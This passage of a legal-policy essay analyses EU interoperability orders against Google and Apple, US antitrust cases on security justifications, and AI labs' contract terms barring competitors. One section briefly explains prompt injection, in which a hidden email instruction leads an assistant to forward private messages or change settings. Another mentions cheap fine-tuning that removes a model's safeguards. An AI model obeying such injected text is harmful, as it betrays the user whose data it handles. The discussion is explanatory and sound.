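Google appealed against the decision in September. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, it told the General Court that the order would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans. It also appealed against a second decision, issued the same day as the first, which requires it to share search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reports a more specific complaint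 about the second order, that people's searches could reach competitors without enough anonymisation.

The concern about Android is reasonable in principle. An assistant with screen automation can open a food-delivery app, choose a meal and enter an address, and the same ability would let a malicious or badly made assistant order things the user did not want. User consent is a weak protection because few people can judge how well an assistant resists attack.

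But the Commission has already given Google much of what this argument supports. Its April draft treated no feature as restricted, and the final version added certification. The search order also lets Google assess whether sharing data with a particular company poses serious cybersecurity or data-protection risks before it hands any over, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). To win on security grounds, Google would need to show that a serious danger remains despite certification, consent and the power to suspend.

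EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap*, a think-tank briefing published in April 2026, proposed opening ordinary app functions to everyone and limiting deep system access to products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission adopted much the same division but left certification to Google's own programme. Certification based on public law would give Google less control, but under the Cyber Resilience Act's original timetable, most of its duties start only in December 2027, four months after the Android deadline.

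### Whether certification gives back what Apple lost

Ribera Martínez thinks the Android decision contradicts the Apple decisions. In 2025 the Commission wrote that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper", but in 2026 it let Google certify its own competitors for the five restricted features. Competitors need these features most, because an assistant that lacks them can hear its user but do very little to help.

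She also argues that the criteria make trust in the developer a factor again, because whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities is largely a judgement about the developer. Nobody can measure "adequately hardened" the way they can check whether an interface returns the right data. She has the same concern about the power to suspend, because the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and Google's automated system for disabling harmful apps has a record of false alarms.

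Outsiders will also find it harder to follow Google's progress. The April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, some of them monthly. Under the final decision, Google must automatically supply a public version of only the final report on each feature, and of the other reports only if the Commission asks.

Ribera Martínez thinks the more likely explanation for the change is that AI agents carry different risks from headphones. This is true of some features. A headset plays whatever sound it receives, but an assistant reads text written by strangers and then acts. Someone could hide an instruction in an email, and the assistant might follow it as though it came from the phone's owner, forwarding private messages or changing a setting. Even a careful, honest developer can build an assistant that is vulnerable to this, so requiring a test before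 granting access makes more sense for an assistant than for a headset.

The five features don't match that risk very well, though. Screen automation, structured integration and system integration let an assistant act, so the case for certification is strong. The other two mainly let it gather information and make suggestions. Yet with the user's consent, an uncertified assistant may receive a live stream from the microphone and camera, which seems at least as sensitive as searching data that apps have already agreed to share. The Commission may have good reasons for drawing the line where it did, but when Ribera Martínez wrote in late July, it had published the measures without its full reasoning.

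An assistant can harm its owner by forwarding their messages even when the operating system works as designed. On the Commission's 2025 reading, that is a failure of security or privacy, and Article 6(7) gives no exception for either. Yet the 2026 decision lets Google set standards for integrity, security and privacy. Either "integrity" now includes some harm to users, and Apple can ask why its own concerns didn't count, or the Commission needs another legal basis for certification.

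Even if agents are more dangerous, that only explains why somebody should test them, not why Google should choose the certifiers and the appeal body. Gemini reads the same emails and is open to the same kind of attack, so Google is not obviously a neutral judge of how much resistance to such attacks is enough.

Still, Google has much less freedom than Apple had with its original request form. It must publish its terms in draft, apply the same criteria to everyone and answer within four weeks. The Apple decisions also left the first review of a request with Apple, and Apple maintains the pool of conciliators from which the outside expert comes. The main difference is that Apple may judge only whether a request falls under Article 6(7), while Google may also judge whether the applicant is good enough. How much that matters will depend on the draft terms due in February, especially on whether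 they turn phrases like "adequately hardened" into tests that competitors can run themselves.

### Apple's challenges in court

No court has yet ruled on what the integrity exception means, or on whether Article 6(7) is lawful. When Apple challenged its designation as a gatekeeper, it argued that the article was disproportionate and violated its right to property under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

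On 8 July 2026 the General Court dismissed the challenge without deciding that point. A company can challenge a general law in this way only if the law is the basis of the contested decision or has a direct legal connection to that decision. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) explains that the Commission had designated Apple under Article 3, which sets out who counts as a gatekeeper, while Article 6(7) "merely defines the interoperability obligations" that follow. The court therefore found Apple's argument inadmissible, despite Apple's objection that it shouldn't have to wait for the Commission to accuse it of a breach before testing the law.

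Apple has better opportunities to challenge the lawfulness of Article 6(7) in two other cases. In T-354/25 it is contesting the decision on connected devices, and in T-359/25 the decision on the request procedure. Both decisions rest directly on Article 6(7), so the reasoning that defeated Apple in July should not prevent the court from considering whether the article is lawful. In the second case, Apple argues that Article 6(7) violates the Charter and that the Commission exceeded its powers and misread the article (Kirkwood, 2026, *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple*). The Commission replies that none of its measures would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code.

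In May 2026 the court allowed the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone can use and alter, to support the Commission in T-359/25. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) described the case as still open in late July, and neither case appears to have produced a judgment by early December. A ruling that "integrity" includes security and privacy would help Google as well as Apple, while a ruling that it excludes them would make the Android certification programme harder to defend.

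### AI labs that are not gatekeepers

In July 2026 the Act had seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. For now, such labs mostly stand to gain from Article 6(7), since they make assistants that could compete with Gemini on Android. They would be the applicants, so a lab that vets its own customers for safety would itself have to meet Google's safety criteria.

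A gatekeeper has these duties only for the services that the Commission has listed in its designation. Google's list includes Android, Search and Chrome but not Gemini, so Article 6(7) would not help a competitor if Google refused to sell it access to a powerful new Gemini model through its cloud. The Android decision directly covers AI models only on the phone. Gemini Nano, a small model that comes preinstalled on Android devices, is part of the listed operating system, and Google already lets outside apps use it. Google must now let competing assistants use it on equal terms with its own services. Those assistants can send requests to Gemini Nano, but the Commission's description of the measure doesn't mention giving them the model's weights.

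A lab could become a gatekeeper. The Act presumes that a company qualifies if it has a large enough turnover or market value and provides a service, of a type listed in the Act, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a smaller company after a market investigation. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's duties would depend on how the Commission classified the service. If it classified ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI would have to share search data. If it classified ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, Article 6(7) would require OpenAI to give outside developers access to the features that ChatGPT makes available to OpenAI's other services.

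It is unclear whether the model behind ChatGPT would count as one of those features. If it did, the integrity exception might not help OpenAI much. Using a model to attack a water utility does not damage ChatGPT itself, so the exception would not apply on the Commission's 2025 reading. OpenAI would probably have to ask the Commission for an exemption on public security grounds, and the Commission would then decide whether the danger justified keeping the model closed.

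## Security justifications in American courts

American antitrust law has no counterpart to the integrity exception. A company accused of shutting out rivals usually raises security as a justification under the rule of reason, in which courts weigh a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits and consider the available alternatives. Courts apply much the same method to agreements under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and to monopolists' conduct under Section 2. A lab that simply refuses to sell to a rival may never need a security justification, because American law rarely requires companies to deal with their rivals.

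### The rule of reason

The Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sets out four steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the restraint substantially harms competition. It can use direct evidence, such as higher prices, or show that the defendant has market power and that the restraint tends to harm competition.
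2. The defendant shows that the restraint also benefits competition, for example by cutting costs or making a product more attractive. The reason must be genuine, so the plaintiff can attack it as a pretext.
3. The plaintiff shows that a substantially less restrictive alternative would achieve the same benefit. It must be "virtually as effective" and must not cost the defendant significantly more.
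4. If the plaintiff cannot show such an alternative, the court balances the harm against the benefit.

Courts rarely reach the defendant's justifications. According to a brief that the Supreme Court cited in 2021, courts had decided 90% of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 at the first step. The two best-known rulings on security come from lawsuits by Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite and runs its own game store.

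### Epic v Apple

In August 2020 Epic activated hidden code in Fortnite that let players pay Epic directly, avoiding the 30% commission that Apple and Google charged. Both companies removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried the Apple case in 2021 without a jury. Epic challenged Apple's rules that iPhone apps must come from its App Store and use its payment system.

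Epic succeeded at the first step. The judge found that Apple handled 52% to 57% of mobile game transactions and had set its commission without regard to its costs. The App Store's operating margin had exceeded 75% for years.

Apple answered that its closed system attracted buyers by making iPhones more secure and private. In surveys, 50% to 62% of iPhone users and 76% to 89% of iPad users called security and privacy important to their purchase. Epic's own chief executive testified that he had bought an iPhone partly for its security and privacy.

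On appeal, Epic argued that security was a social goal that antitrust law should ignore. The Ninth Circuit held that Epic had raised this point too late. It also disagreed with the point, reasoning that Apple's restrictions widened the choice between brands by letting buyers choose between a closed system and more open Android phones.

Epic then had to show a less restrictive alternative, and it pointed to Apple's Macs. Mac users can download software from anywhere. Developers can submit it to Apple for an automated malware scan, and unscanned software carries a warning. On the iPhone, Apple also has people review each app. A reviewer can notice that an app does not match its description, or ask why a noughts-and-crosses game requests the user's health data.

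The judge found that no automated system could do this part of the review. Epic's security expert had not considered fraud, and acknowledged that doing so might change his opinion of human review. Apple's evidence was also modest. The judge found only "some evidence" that Macs had more malware than iPhones, and a report that attributed Android's higher malware rate to apps from open stores. But Epic had the burden of proof at this step, so this was enough. A future plaintiff could reopen the question of automation, since a language model can now compare an app's description with the permissions it requests.

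Epic also suggested that Apple keep its human reviewers but let developers distribute approved apps through any store. The Ninth Circuit accepted that this would protect users just as well. Epic still lost because Apple had a second justification, payment for developers' use of its technology, and Epic offered no workable way for Apple to collect it. When the judge asked, Epic replied that "Apple can charge." According to an analysis in the National Law Review, Epic might have won with a more detailed proposal.

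Much the same proposal badly damaged Apple's defence in the *Kent* case in London, where Apple had to justify its restrictions. In California, Epic had to design a complete replacement for Apple's system, including how Apple would be paid.

The Ninth Circuit required a final balancing step but expected it to change few results, because a restraint with no less restrictive alternative will usually be lawful on balance. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, welcomed the requirement but thought the court had reduced its value.

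Apple did lose on one rule, which stopped developers from telling users about other ways to pay. The judge found this rule unfair under California's Unfair Competition Law, which can apply even when a federal antitrust claim fails for lack of proof. This law could matter to AI labs, many of which are based in California.

### Epic v Google

A San Francisco jury ruled unanimously for Epic against Google in December 2023, even though Google's Android was more open than the iPhone. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025).

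Android users could install apps from other stores or directly from a developer's website, but Google made this difficult. Android blocked direct downloads by default, and users who changed the setting had to click through as many as 14 warning screens. Of the people who began to download Fortnite this way, 35% gave up after seeing the warnings.

Google said it used the warning screens because of concerns about trust and safety. The Ninth Circuit noted that the screens were not based on any assessment of the source and would appear for a trusted developer as well as for a site called "illstealyourinfo.com". A general warning can still be useful, since Google had checked neither site, but Google could have given it once. Each further screen mainly made downloading more tedious.

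Google also paid companies to avoid its competitors. It shared revenue with some phone makers that installed no other app store, and gave 22 leading game developers cash and other benefits not to launch on other Android stores. Security does not explain these payments, because paying a game developer to stay away from a store did nothing to make the store safer. If Google thought a competing store was dangerous, it could have set safety standards for it. By 2020 the Play Store accounted for 95% of Android app downloads in the United States.

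### Why the results differed

Google argued that Apple's victory over Epic should help it, because the judge in that case had found that Apple and Google competed for mobile game transactions. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply the same market definition. Epic was now challenging Google's treatment of phone makers and other Android stores, so it made sense to define the market as Android app distribution. Google had far more power in that market than Apple had in a market that included Android.

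Epic had tried to define an equally narrow market in the Apple case, covering only iPhone apps. This required it to show that buyers did not generally know about Apple's restrictions when they chose an iPhone, and it produced no evidence of this. Apple had kept much the same rules since the App Store's early days. Google, by contrast, had offered an open system and then made deals that kept competitors out.

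The choice between judge and jury also mattered. The judge in the Apple case explained her findings in 180 pages, including why human review was useful. Google faced a jury partly because it had demanded one for its own claims against Epic. Shortly before the trial, Google asked for a judge to decide Epic's claims instead, but the court refused to split the case. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so it is unclear whether the jurors disbelieved Google's security argument or thought the harm outweighed the security benefit.

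The jury instructions on the monopolization claim also required Google to justify its conduct by proving that the conduct was reasonably necessary to benefit consumers in the same market that it harmed. Google wanted the jury to consider benefits in related markets too, including its competition with Apple. The Ninth Circuit said that the law on this was unsettled, but that any mistake made no difference because the jury also found against Google on a claim without that limit.

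Appeals courts also defer to findings of fact, which helps explain how the same court could uphold both results. The rulings therefore do not establish that closed app stores are lawful or that warning screens are illegal. But they suggest that a company has a better chance if it can show what its security measure catches, as Apple did with human review.

### Security measures in the Google remedy

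In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry competing app stores inside the Play Store and let them offer the Play Store's catalogue of apps. Google objected that this imposed a duty to deal with competitors. The Ninth Circuit answered that a court can impose such a duty as a remedy on a company that has broken the law, even if the company had no such duty before.

The order lets Google take reasonable measures to keep the stores and their apps safe, as long as these are comparable to the checks it already uses for ordinary apps. Google may also charge a reasonable fee based on its actual costs. The Ninth Circuit rejected Google's request for a rule requiring only that fees be equal, because Google could then exclude every store by charging them all the same exorbitant fee.

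A three-person technical committee handles disputes. Epic and Google each choose one member, and those two choose the third. In a dispute over a technical requirement, Google must show that the requirement is "strictly necessary" for safety and security. A defendant that has lost therefore carries the burden that Epic carried in the Apple case. An AI lab that lost a similar case might have to justify each condition in its vetting programme.

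Former national security officials warned that the order would make it easier for malicious companies to reach Android users. Microsoft, which had its own interest in weakening Google's control, replied that Europe had already made Google allow other payment methods without a security catastrophe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law told the Supreme Court that an unaccountable committee should not make core security decisions (CCPL, 2025). That objection has some merit, but Judge Donato kept the power to settle disputes the committee cannot resolve, and the alternative was to leave those decisions to Google, which had just lost an antitrust case.

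Google and Epic tried to replace much of the order with a settlement in late 2025. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist, told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help competing stores overcome Google's advantage quickly enough. The companies withdrew it in July 2026. *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Google was to begin carrying competing stores in the American Play Store on 22 July under the original order. Google requires these stores to block malware and let users update and remove apps, according to an article quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026).

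The dispute over warnings soon returned in August, when Judge Donato gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens that stood between users and competing stores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). He called these obstacles "anti-competitive friction" (Law360, *'Anticompetitive Friction'*). Google could therefore check the stores for malware but could not use the installation process to discourage people from choosing them. Enforcing that distinction takes continuing work, and the judge had already asked for monthly reports on Google's compliance.

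### The dealer-data cases

The closest American dispute to one about an AI lab's API concerned software for car dealers. Dealers keep their business records in a "dealer management system", and the main suppliers are CDK Global and Reynolds and Reynolds. Dealers gave their login details to a smaller company, Authenticom, whose software automatically copied data from these systems for use in other companies' applications.

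Reynolds ran a closed system, whose licence forbade this kind of copying. CDK had an open system but decided to close it, and the two companies made agreements in 2015 to ease the change. In *Authenticom, Inc. v. Reynolds and Reynolds Co* (2017), the Seventh Circuit considered these agreements, which let the companies' own subsidiaries keep getting data while Authenticom, their competitor, lost access.

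CDK and Reynolds defended the agreements partly on security grounds, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service. The concern was plausible, because a company that holds many dealers' passwords is an attractive target for thieves. But security alone does not explain why the subsidiaries kept their access. CDK and Reynolds may have found their own subsidiaries easier to supervise, or needed time to move them to another system. A court would have had to examine those explanations and whether Authenticom could have used separate logins with limited permissions.

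Authenticom sued in 2017, saying that the loss of data threatened its survival. In July a federal judge in Wisconsin found it likely to succeed and ordered CDK and Reynolds to restore its access while the case continued. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, overturned the order in November. Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Rejects Preliminary Injunction As Overbroad* (2017) explains that the order went beyond preserving the existing situation and imposed a duty to deal. The order did not address the agreements between the two companies that Authenticom had challenged, and the appeals court did not decide whether those agreements were lawful.

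The case moved to a federal court in Chicago, which combined it with claims by dealers and application companies. In 2018 the court let most of Authenticom's claims proceed, and in 2023 it allowed the central conspiracy claims to go towards trial. By then Reynolds had settled with the dealers for $29.5 million. In 2024 CDK agreed to pay the dealers $100 million and the application companies $630 million. These sums suggest CDK saw a serious risk of losing, but the settlements left the security argument undecided.

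Arizona addressed the problem with its Dealer Data Security Law of 2019, which restricts practices that lawmakers considered anticompetitive and lets dealers authorise outside companies to use their data. CDK and Reynolds challenged the law in court but failed to block it while the case proceeded, according to Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Denial Of Preliminary Injunction*. However, dealers have a stronger claim to their own business records than Kestrel has to Arden's model.

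For an AI customer, the delay may matter more than the eventual result. CDK's largest settlements came seven years after Authenticom sued, and Google opened the Play Store to competing stores almost six years after Epic sued. Judge Donato could order access because a jury had already found Google liable, while the judge in Wisconsin had tried to order it before any trial. If Kestrel needs Arden's model within months, it would probably need a pretrial order like the one Authenticom lost.

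### The Justice Department's case against Apple

In March 2024 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in New Jersey, accusing it of monopolising smartphones. They say Apple limits how well other companies' smartwatches, digital wallets, messaging apps and game-streaming services work with the iPhone, so that customers find it harder to leave.

The complaint against Apple calls the company's privacy and security justifications an "elastic shield" that stretches or contracts to suit its business interests. It points out, for example, that Apple left messages between iPhones and Android phones unencrypted, and that it took billions of dollars a year to make Google its default search engine although more private ones existed. Such choices make it harder to argue that security required a particular restriction, if Apple accepted a similar risk when that was profitable. They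 don't prove that Apple's security claims are false, because a company can value security and still give some of it up for money.

A lab could face the same argument. Suppose Arden barred Kestrel over the risk of stolen logins but kept selling the model to a large bank with weaker login rules. Arden would have to explain why the bank was safer, and its security justification would be harder to believe because the bank, unlike Kestrel, does not compete with Arden Guard.

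Apple asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss the case, arguing that its limits on outside access were reasonable. Neals refused in June 2025, finding that the government had adequately alleged monopoly power, according to Mintz (2025). A judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true at that stage, so Neals did not decide whether Apple's security reasons were genuine. In its formal answer the following month, Apple again relied on privacy and security and said the government misunderstood its design choices.

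The case was still far from a decision in late 2026. The Irish Times' *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026) reported that Apple had made several offers to end it. PYMNTS reported that a trial was unlikely before 2027 and that the states might not support a settlement. In September Apple asked for more time, which the plaintiffs opposed. In October the two sides were deadlocked over collecting newer documents, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026). Epic and other developers were also objecting to a possible settlement that month. Apple and the Justice Department do not appear to have settled by early December.

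### Who must prove that an alternative works

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to prove that a less restrictive measure would work, whereas in Europe a dominant firm has to prove that none would. This difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it often will be with a new AI model.

Suppose Kestrel has overcome the American limits on the duty to deal and shown that Arden's closure harmed competition. As before, closure means 100 break-ins a year and open access means 130. Kestrel's expert predicts 103 break-ins under vetted access, while Arden's expert predicts 125. Nobody has tried vetted access with this model, and the judge finds both estimates equally believable. Arden would probably lose in Europe, where it must prove that it needed to exclude Kestrel, but would probably win in the United States, where Kestrel must prove that vetting works.

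Even if both sides accepted the figure of 103, Kestrel might not win in an American court. Vetting would prevent 27 of the 30 additional break-ins, and a judge would have to decide whether 90% of the benefit is "virtually as effective". The answer could depend on what the other three intruders might attack. Kestrel would also have to show that vetting would not significantly increase Arden's costs, perhaps by offering to pay for it.

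Kestrel could avoid Epic's mistake by proposing a detailed system, with specific identity checks, rules for secure devices and a fee for access. It could use Anthropic's verification programme as a working example and demand Arden's internal test results through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Because a plaintiff can use the defendant's own records, the American burden is less severe than it first appears, though discovery helps less when the defendant never tested the alternative.

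Arden might have more trouble with the second step. The security argument helped Apple because iPhone buyers wanted security, but the water utility never bought Arden's model or its scanner. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was a danger to public safety. Arden could argue that hospitals prefer a supplier whose technology does not help criminals, but it would need evidence. If a jury received the same instruction as in the Google case, it could count only benefits to consumers in the market that the closure harmed, so attacks prevented elsewhere might not count.

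If only Arden has a model this capable, the Ninth Circuit's point about choice between brands would not help it either, because Kestrel would have no open version to choose. American judges would still be reluctant to make a lab supply a dangerous model to anyone who asks. They could avoid doing so by finding no duty to deal, or by ordering access only for customers who pass security checks.

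## Contract terms that bar competitors from using a model

A lab can sell to everyone, including rivals, under a contract that forbids using the model to compete with the lab. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have such terms. Unlike identity checks and blocked capabilities, which apply to customers in any business, these terms restrict only competitors. A lab that defends them on safety grounds has to explain why competing with it makes a customer a safety risk.

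### What the terms forbid

The main terms for business customers are in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

| Lab | What customers may not do | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Models that classify or organise data, if the customer keeps them to itself; fine-tuning OpenAI's models on OpenAI's service |
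| Anthropic | Use the service to "build a competing product or service", including by training competing models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google | Use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services", or extract or replicate its models | None |

Google's ban used to be wider. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using its services to develop any machine learning models, even ones that did not compete with Google's. Until July 2024, Meta barred people from using its open-weight Llama models to improve other language models, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley.

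The labs generally don't claim to own their models' output. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, people who use ChatGPT own its output but may not use that output to develop competing models.

Anthropic's clause is the broadest of the three because it covers products as well as models. Kestrel doesn't train models, but its scanner competes with Arden Guard, so a clause like Anthropic's could stop Kestrel from running its scanner on Arden's model. Taken literally, Anthropic's clause would also cover companies that build coding tools on Claude, since those tools compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic sells to such companies, so it evidently does not apply the clause that way. But when many customers arguably break a rule, a lab can choose which of them to cut off.

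Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rule, and it accepts no liability for the customer's lost profits. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice.

### The safety argument

The clauses don't explain why the labs forbid competition. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page, gives two reasons, of which safety comes first. A model trained on Claude's output won't have Anthropic's safety measures, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use it. The full argument needs three premises:

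1. A distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards.
2. Copying spreads dangerous abilities to people who would not otherwise have them.
3. A ban makes such copies rarer, or at least delays them.

A copy of a model made by distillation can lose the original's safeguards. Much of a lab's protection comes from the classifiers and account monitoring around its model, and distillation copies only the model's answers. Whoever trains the copy also chooses the training examples and can leave out every refusal. Refusals that do carry over may not last. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which fine-tuning that cost less than a dollar removed ChatGPT's safeguards. But a competitor can add its own safeguards, and a careful one might make its copy safer than the original. The danger depends on how careful the copier is, which has little to do with whether it competes with the lab.

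Copying spreads a model's abilities. Henderson and Lemley report that distillation can produce small models that perform almost as well as much more expensive ones, at least on particular tasks. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers used Llama's open weights and answers from ChatGPT to train Alpaca, a small model whose output resembled ChatGPT's.

The danger of copying a model depends partly on what the original model will output. If Arden's classifiers block exploit code, a copier can collect little of it, although the copy may still become better at programming in general. The danger also depends on how much risk the copy adds to what already exists. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind, so a copy of a leading model would probably make a dangerous ability available months rather than years earlier.

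It is much less clear that a contract slows copying. In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley described a flood of datasets made from other companies' models despite the bans, and knew of no lab that had sued to enforce its terms. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a customer posts a model's answers online, a stranger who never accepted the terms can train on them.

Labs can slow copying by technical means, such as closing accounts or using classifiers meant to detect distillation, like those in Claude Fable 5. The contract gives the lab grounds to close an account. It also deters companies that keep their promises, but those companies are probably the least likely to release a dangerous copy.

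Even if all three premises hold, the ban is poorly matched to the danger. Anthropic allows customers to train tools for tasks such as summarising text, sorting content and detecting anomalies, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. This is a reasonable rough division by risk, because a chatbot can help with more kinds of crime than a tool that sorts customer reviews. But Anthropic's stated test is whether the new model competes with its own, so the ban covers a well-funded lab with an excellent safety team and may not cover a careless company whose model serves a niche Anthropic ignores.

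OpenAI's exceptions fit the safety argument somewhat better. A classifier that stays inside one company can't spread, and OpenAI can monitor a model that a customer fine-tunes on its service. Both exceptions also suit OpenAI commercially, since neither lets the customer sell a rival model that runs outside OpenAI's service.

A term designed only for safety would set conditions that a competitor could meet. It might allow training on a model's output if the new model passes specified tests and its developer monitors who uses it. Anthropic will consider giving written permission, but its help page doesn't list what an applicant would have to show.

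None of the three premises supports a ban on competing products that merely run on the lab's model. Kestrel's scanner sends requests to Arden's servers, where Arden's safeguards and monitoring still apply. Arden may have other safety reasons to restrict the scanner, such as the risk that its users will obtain attack code, but those would apply equally to a scanner that did not compete with Arden Guard.

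### The argument against free-riding

Anthropic's second reason is commercial. It says customers who train competing models on Claude's output are using its "infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". Suppose Arden spends €300 million developing a model, and a rival pays €3 million in API fees for enough answers to train a copy that is nearly as good. The rival can charge much less because it has less to recover. If Arden expects this to happen again, it may not fund another model.

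This argument explains the ban's focus on competitors far better than safety does. Arden loses few sales to a copy that never competes with it, however dangerous the copy may be. The argument also has some weight in competition law, since European and American courts worry that forced sharing discourages investment.

Henderson and Lemley find the labs' position hypocritical. The labs trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and argue in court that this is fair use under American copyright law. Yet they forbid others to learn from the labs' models in much the same way. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the economic argument, because copying could discourage investment in new models regardless of how the labs obtained their data.

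Henderson and Lemley also point out that trade secret law deliberately permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. It is unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, but the rule shows that lawmakers have not always protected a company's investment from competitors who learn from its products.

The free-riding argument doesn't justify banning Kestrel's scanner either. Kestrel pays Arden's price for every answer and makes no copy. If the price is too low to support Arden's research, Arden can raise it for everyone.

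### Whether courts would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would enforce contract terms that bar competitors from using a model. A lab probably can't sue for copyright infringement, because copyright requires a human author and a model's output usually has none. Most labs have also given their customers whatever rights they had in the output. If a court did recognise a copyright, the defendant could raise copyright misuse as a defence. In *Lasercomb* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from competing for 99 years.

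The lab could sue for breach of contract instead. Contracts come under state law, however, and federal copyright law overrides state rules that create similar rights of their own. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts disagree about how far it reaches:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only two parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed it.
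- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by a website that transcribed song lyrics. Genius said Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim tried to control copying, which is copyright's job.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected claims against a company that had collected and sold public posts from X. The judge said X was trying to create a private copyright system that would override fair use and lock up material that Congress had left open to all.

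Henderson and Lemley think the reasoning in the Genius and X cases applies closely to distillation, because a lab that disclaims ownership of its model's output is still trying to control what people do with it. They consider bans on competition the least likely of all AI terms to survive. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonation or writing malicious code, have a better chance because they protect the public and do not simply restrict copying. A lab therefore has a legal incentive to describe a ban on competition as a safety measure. This is one more reason to check whether the ban's wording fits that description.

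A customer who lies to get access is in a weaker position. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn and won its argument that this did not break American anti-hacking law. But Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) reports that a court then ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and creating fake accounts. The companies settled before the court had dealt with all of hiQ's defences.

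Courts may get few chances to decide whether these terms are enforceable for AI. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms, most disputes go to private arbitration, although either lab could still ask a court to order a customer to stop. More importantly, a lab that sells access through an API rarely needs to sue, because it can close the customer's account. It can therefore keep a competitor out even if no court would enforce the term, so competition law matters more here than contract law.

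### When a condition is worse than a refusal

American courts are more suspicious of a company that deals with rivals only if they agree not to compete than of one that refuses to deal with them at all. A rival that Arden turns away gets less, but it can buy another lab's model and keep competing. If the rival instead abandons its own scanner in return for Arden's model, hospitals have one fewer scanner to choose from.

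When LinkedIn tried to block hiQ from its site, hiQ argued that this was an unlawful refusal to deal. A federal court in California found that antitrust claim implausible in 2020, according to Henderson and Lemley. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service had more success in *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, where they challenged a condition rather than a refusal to deal.

The subscribers sued in January 2022. Their first complaint challenged several practices, including LinkedIn's accumulation of data and an alleged agreement with Facebook to divide markets. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Dismisses Class Action Suit Against Social Networking Company* (2023) reports that Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed that complaint in March 2023. In a later version, the subscribers alleged that LinkedIn gave potential rivals better access to its APIs if they agreed not to compete with it. They said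 this left LinkedIn with fewer competitors and let it overcharge for subscriptions. The judge allowed this claim to proceed in March 2024.

The two sides reached a settlement after mediation. For three years, LinkedIn would not have used or enforced the non-compete terms in its private API agreements, according to MLex's *LinkedIn customers seek US settlement in social networking monopolization case* (2025). PYMNTS reported that the roughly 9 million subscribers covered by the case would have received no money and that their lawyers planned to ask for up to $4 million in fees.

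On 17 December 2025 the judge refused to give the settlement preliminary approval. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn, Plaintiffs Denied Settlement in Monopolization Lawsuit* (2025) reports that he found "several obvious deficiencies", including the three-year limit. He considered only whether the deal was good enough for subscribers, and no court appears to have decided since then whether LinkedIn's terms were lawful. *Crowder* therefore shows that a claim about conditional access can survive an early challenge, but it doesn't show that such a claim can win.

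Accounts of the condition differ. JD Supra's *The Northern District Rejects Settlement Attempt on Unlawful Monopolization Claims Against LinkedIn* describes a requirement that rivals not compete with LinkedIn. Law360's *Crowder et al v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022) describes a narrower promise not to use LinkedIn's data for a competing network. AI labs' terms are closer to the narrower version. A company that buys access to Claude can still develop a competing model, as long as it doesn't use Claude to do so.

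That makes the labs' terms easier to defend, but the difference may shrink as AI writes more software. If a company's engineers use Claude to write nearly all their code, a ban on using Claude to build a competing product comes close to a ban on building one. The company could switch to another lab's model, but that would not help much if every leading lab has a similar term.

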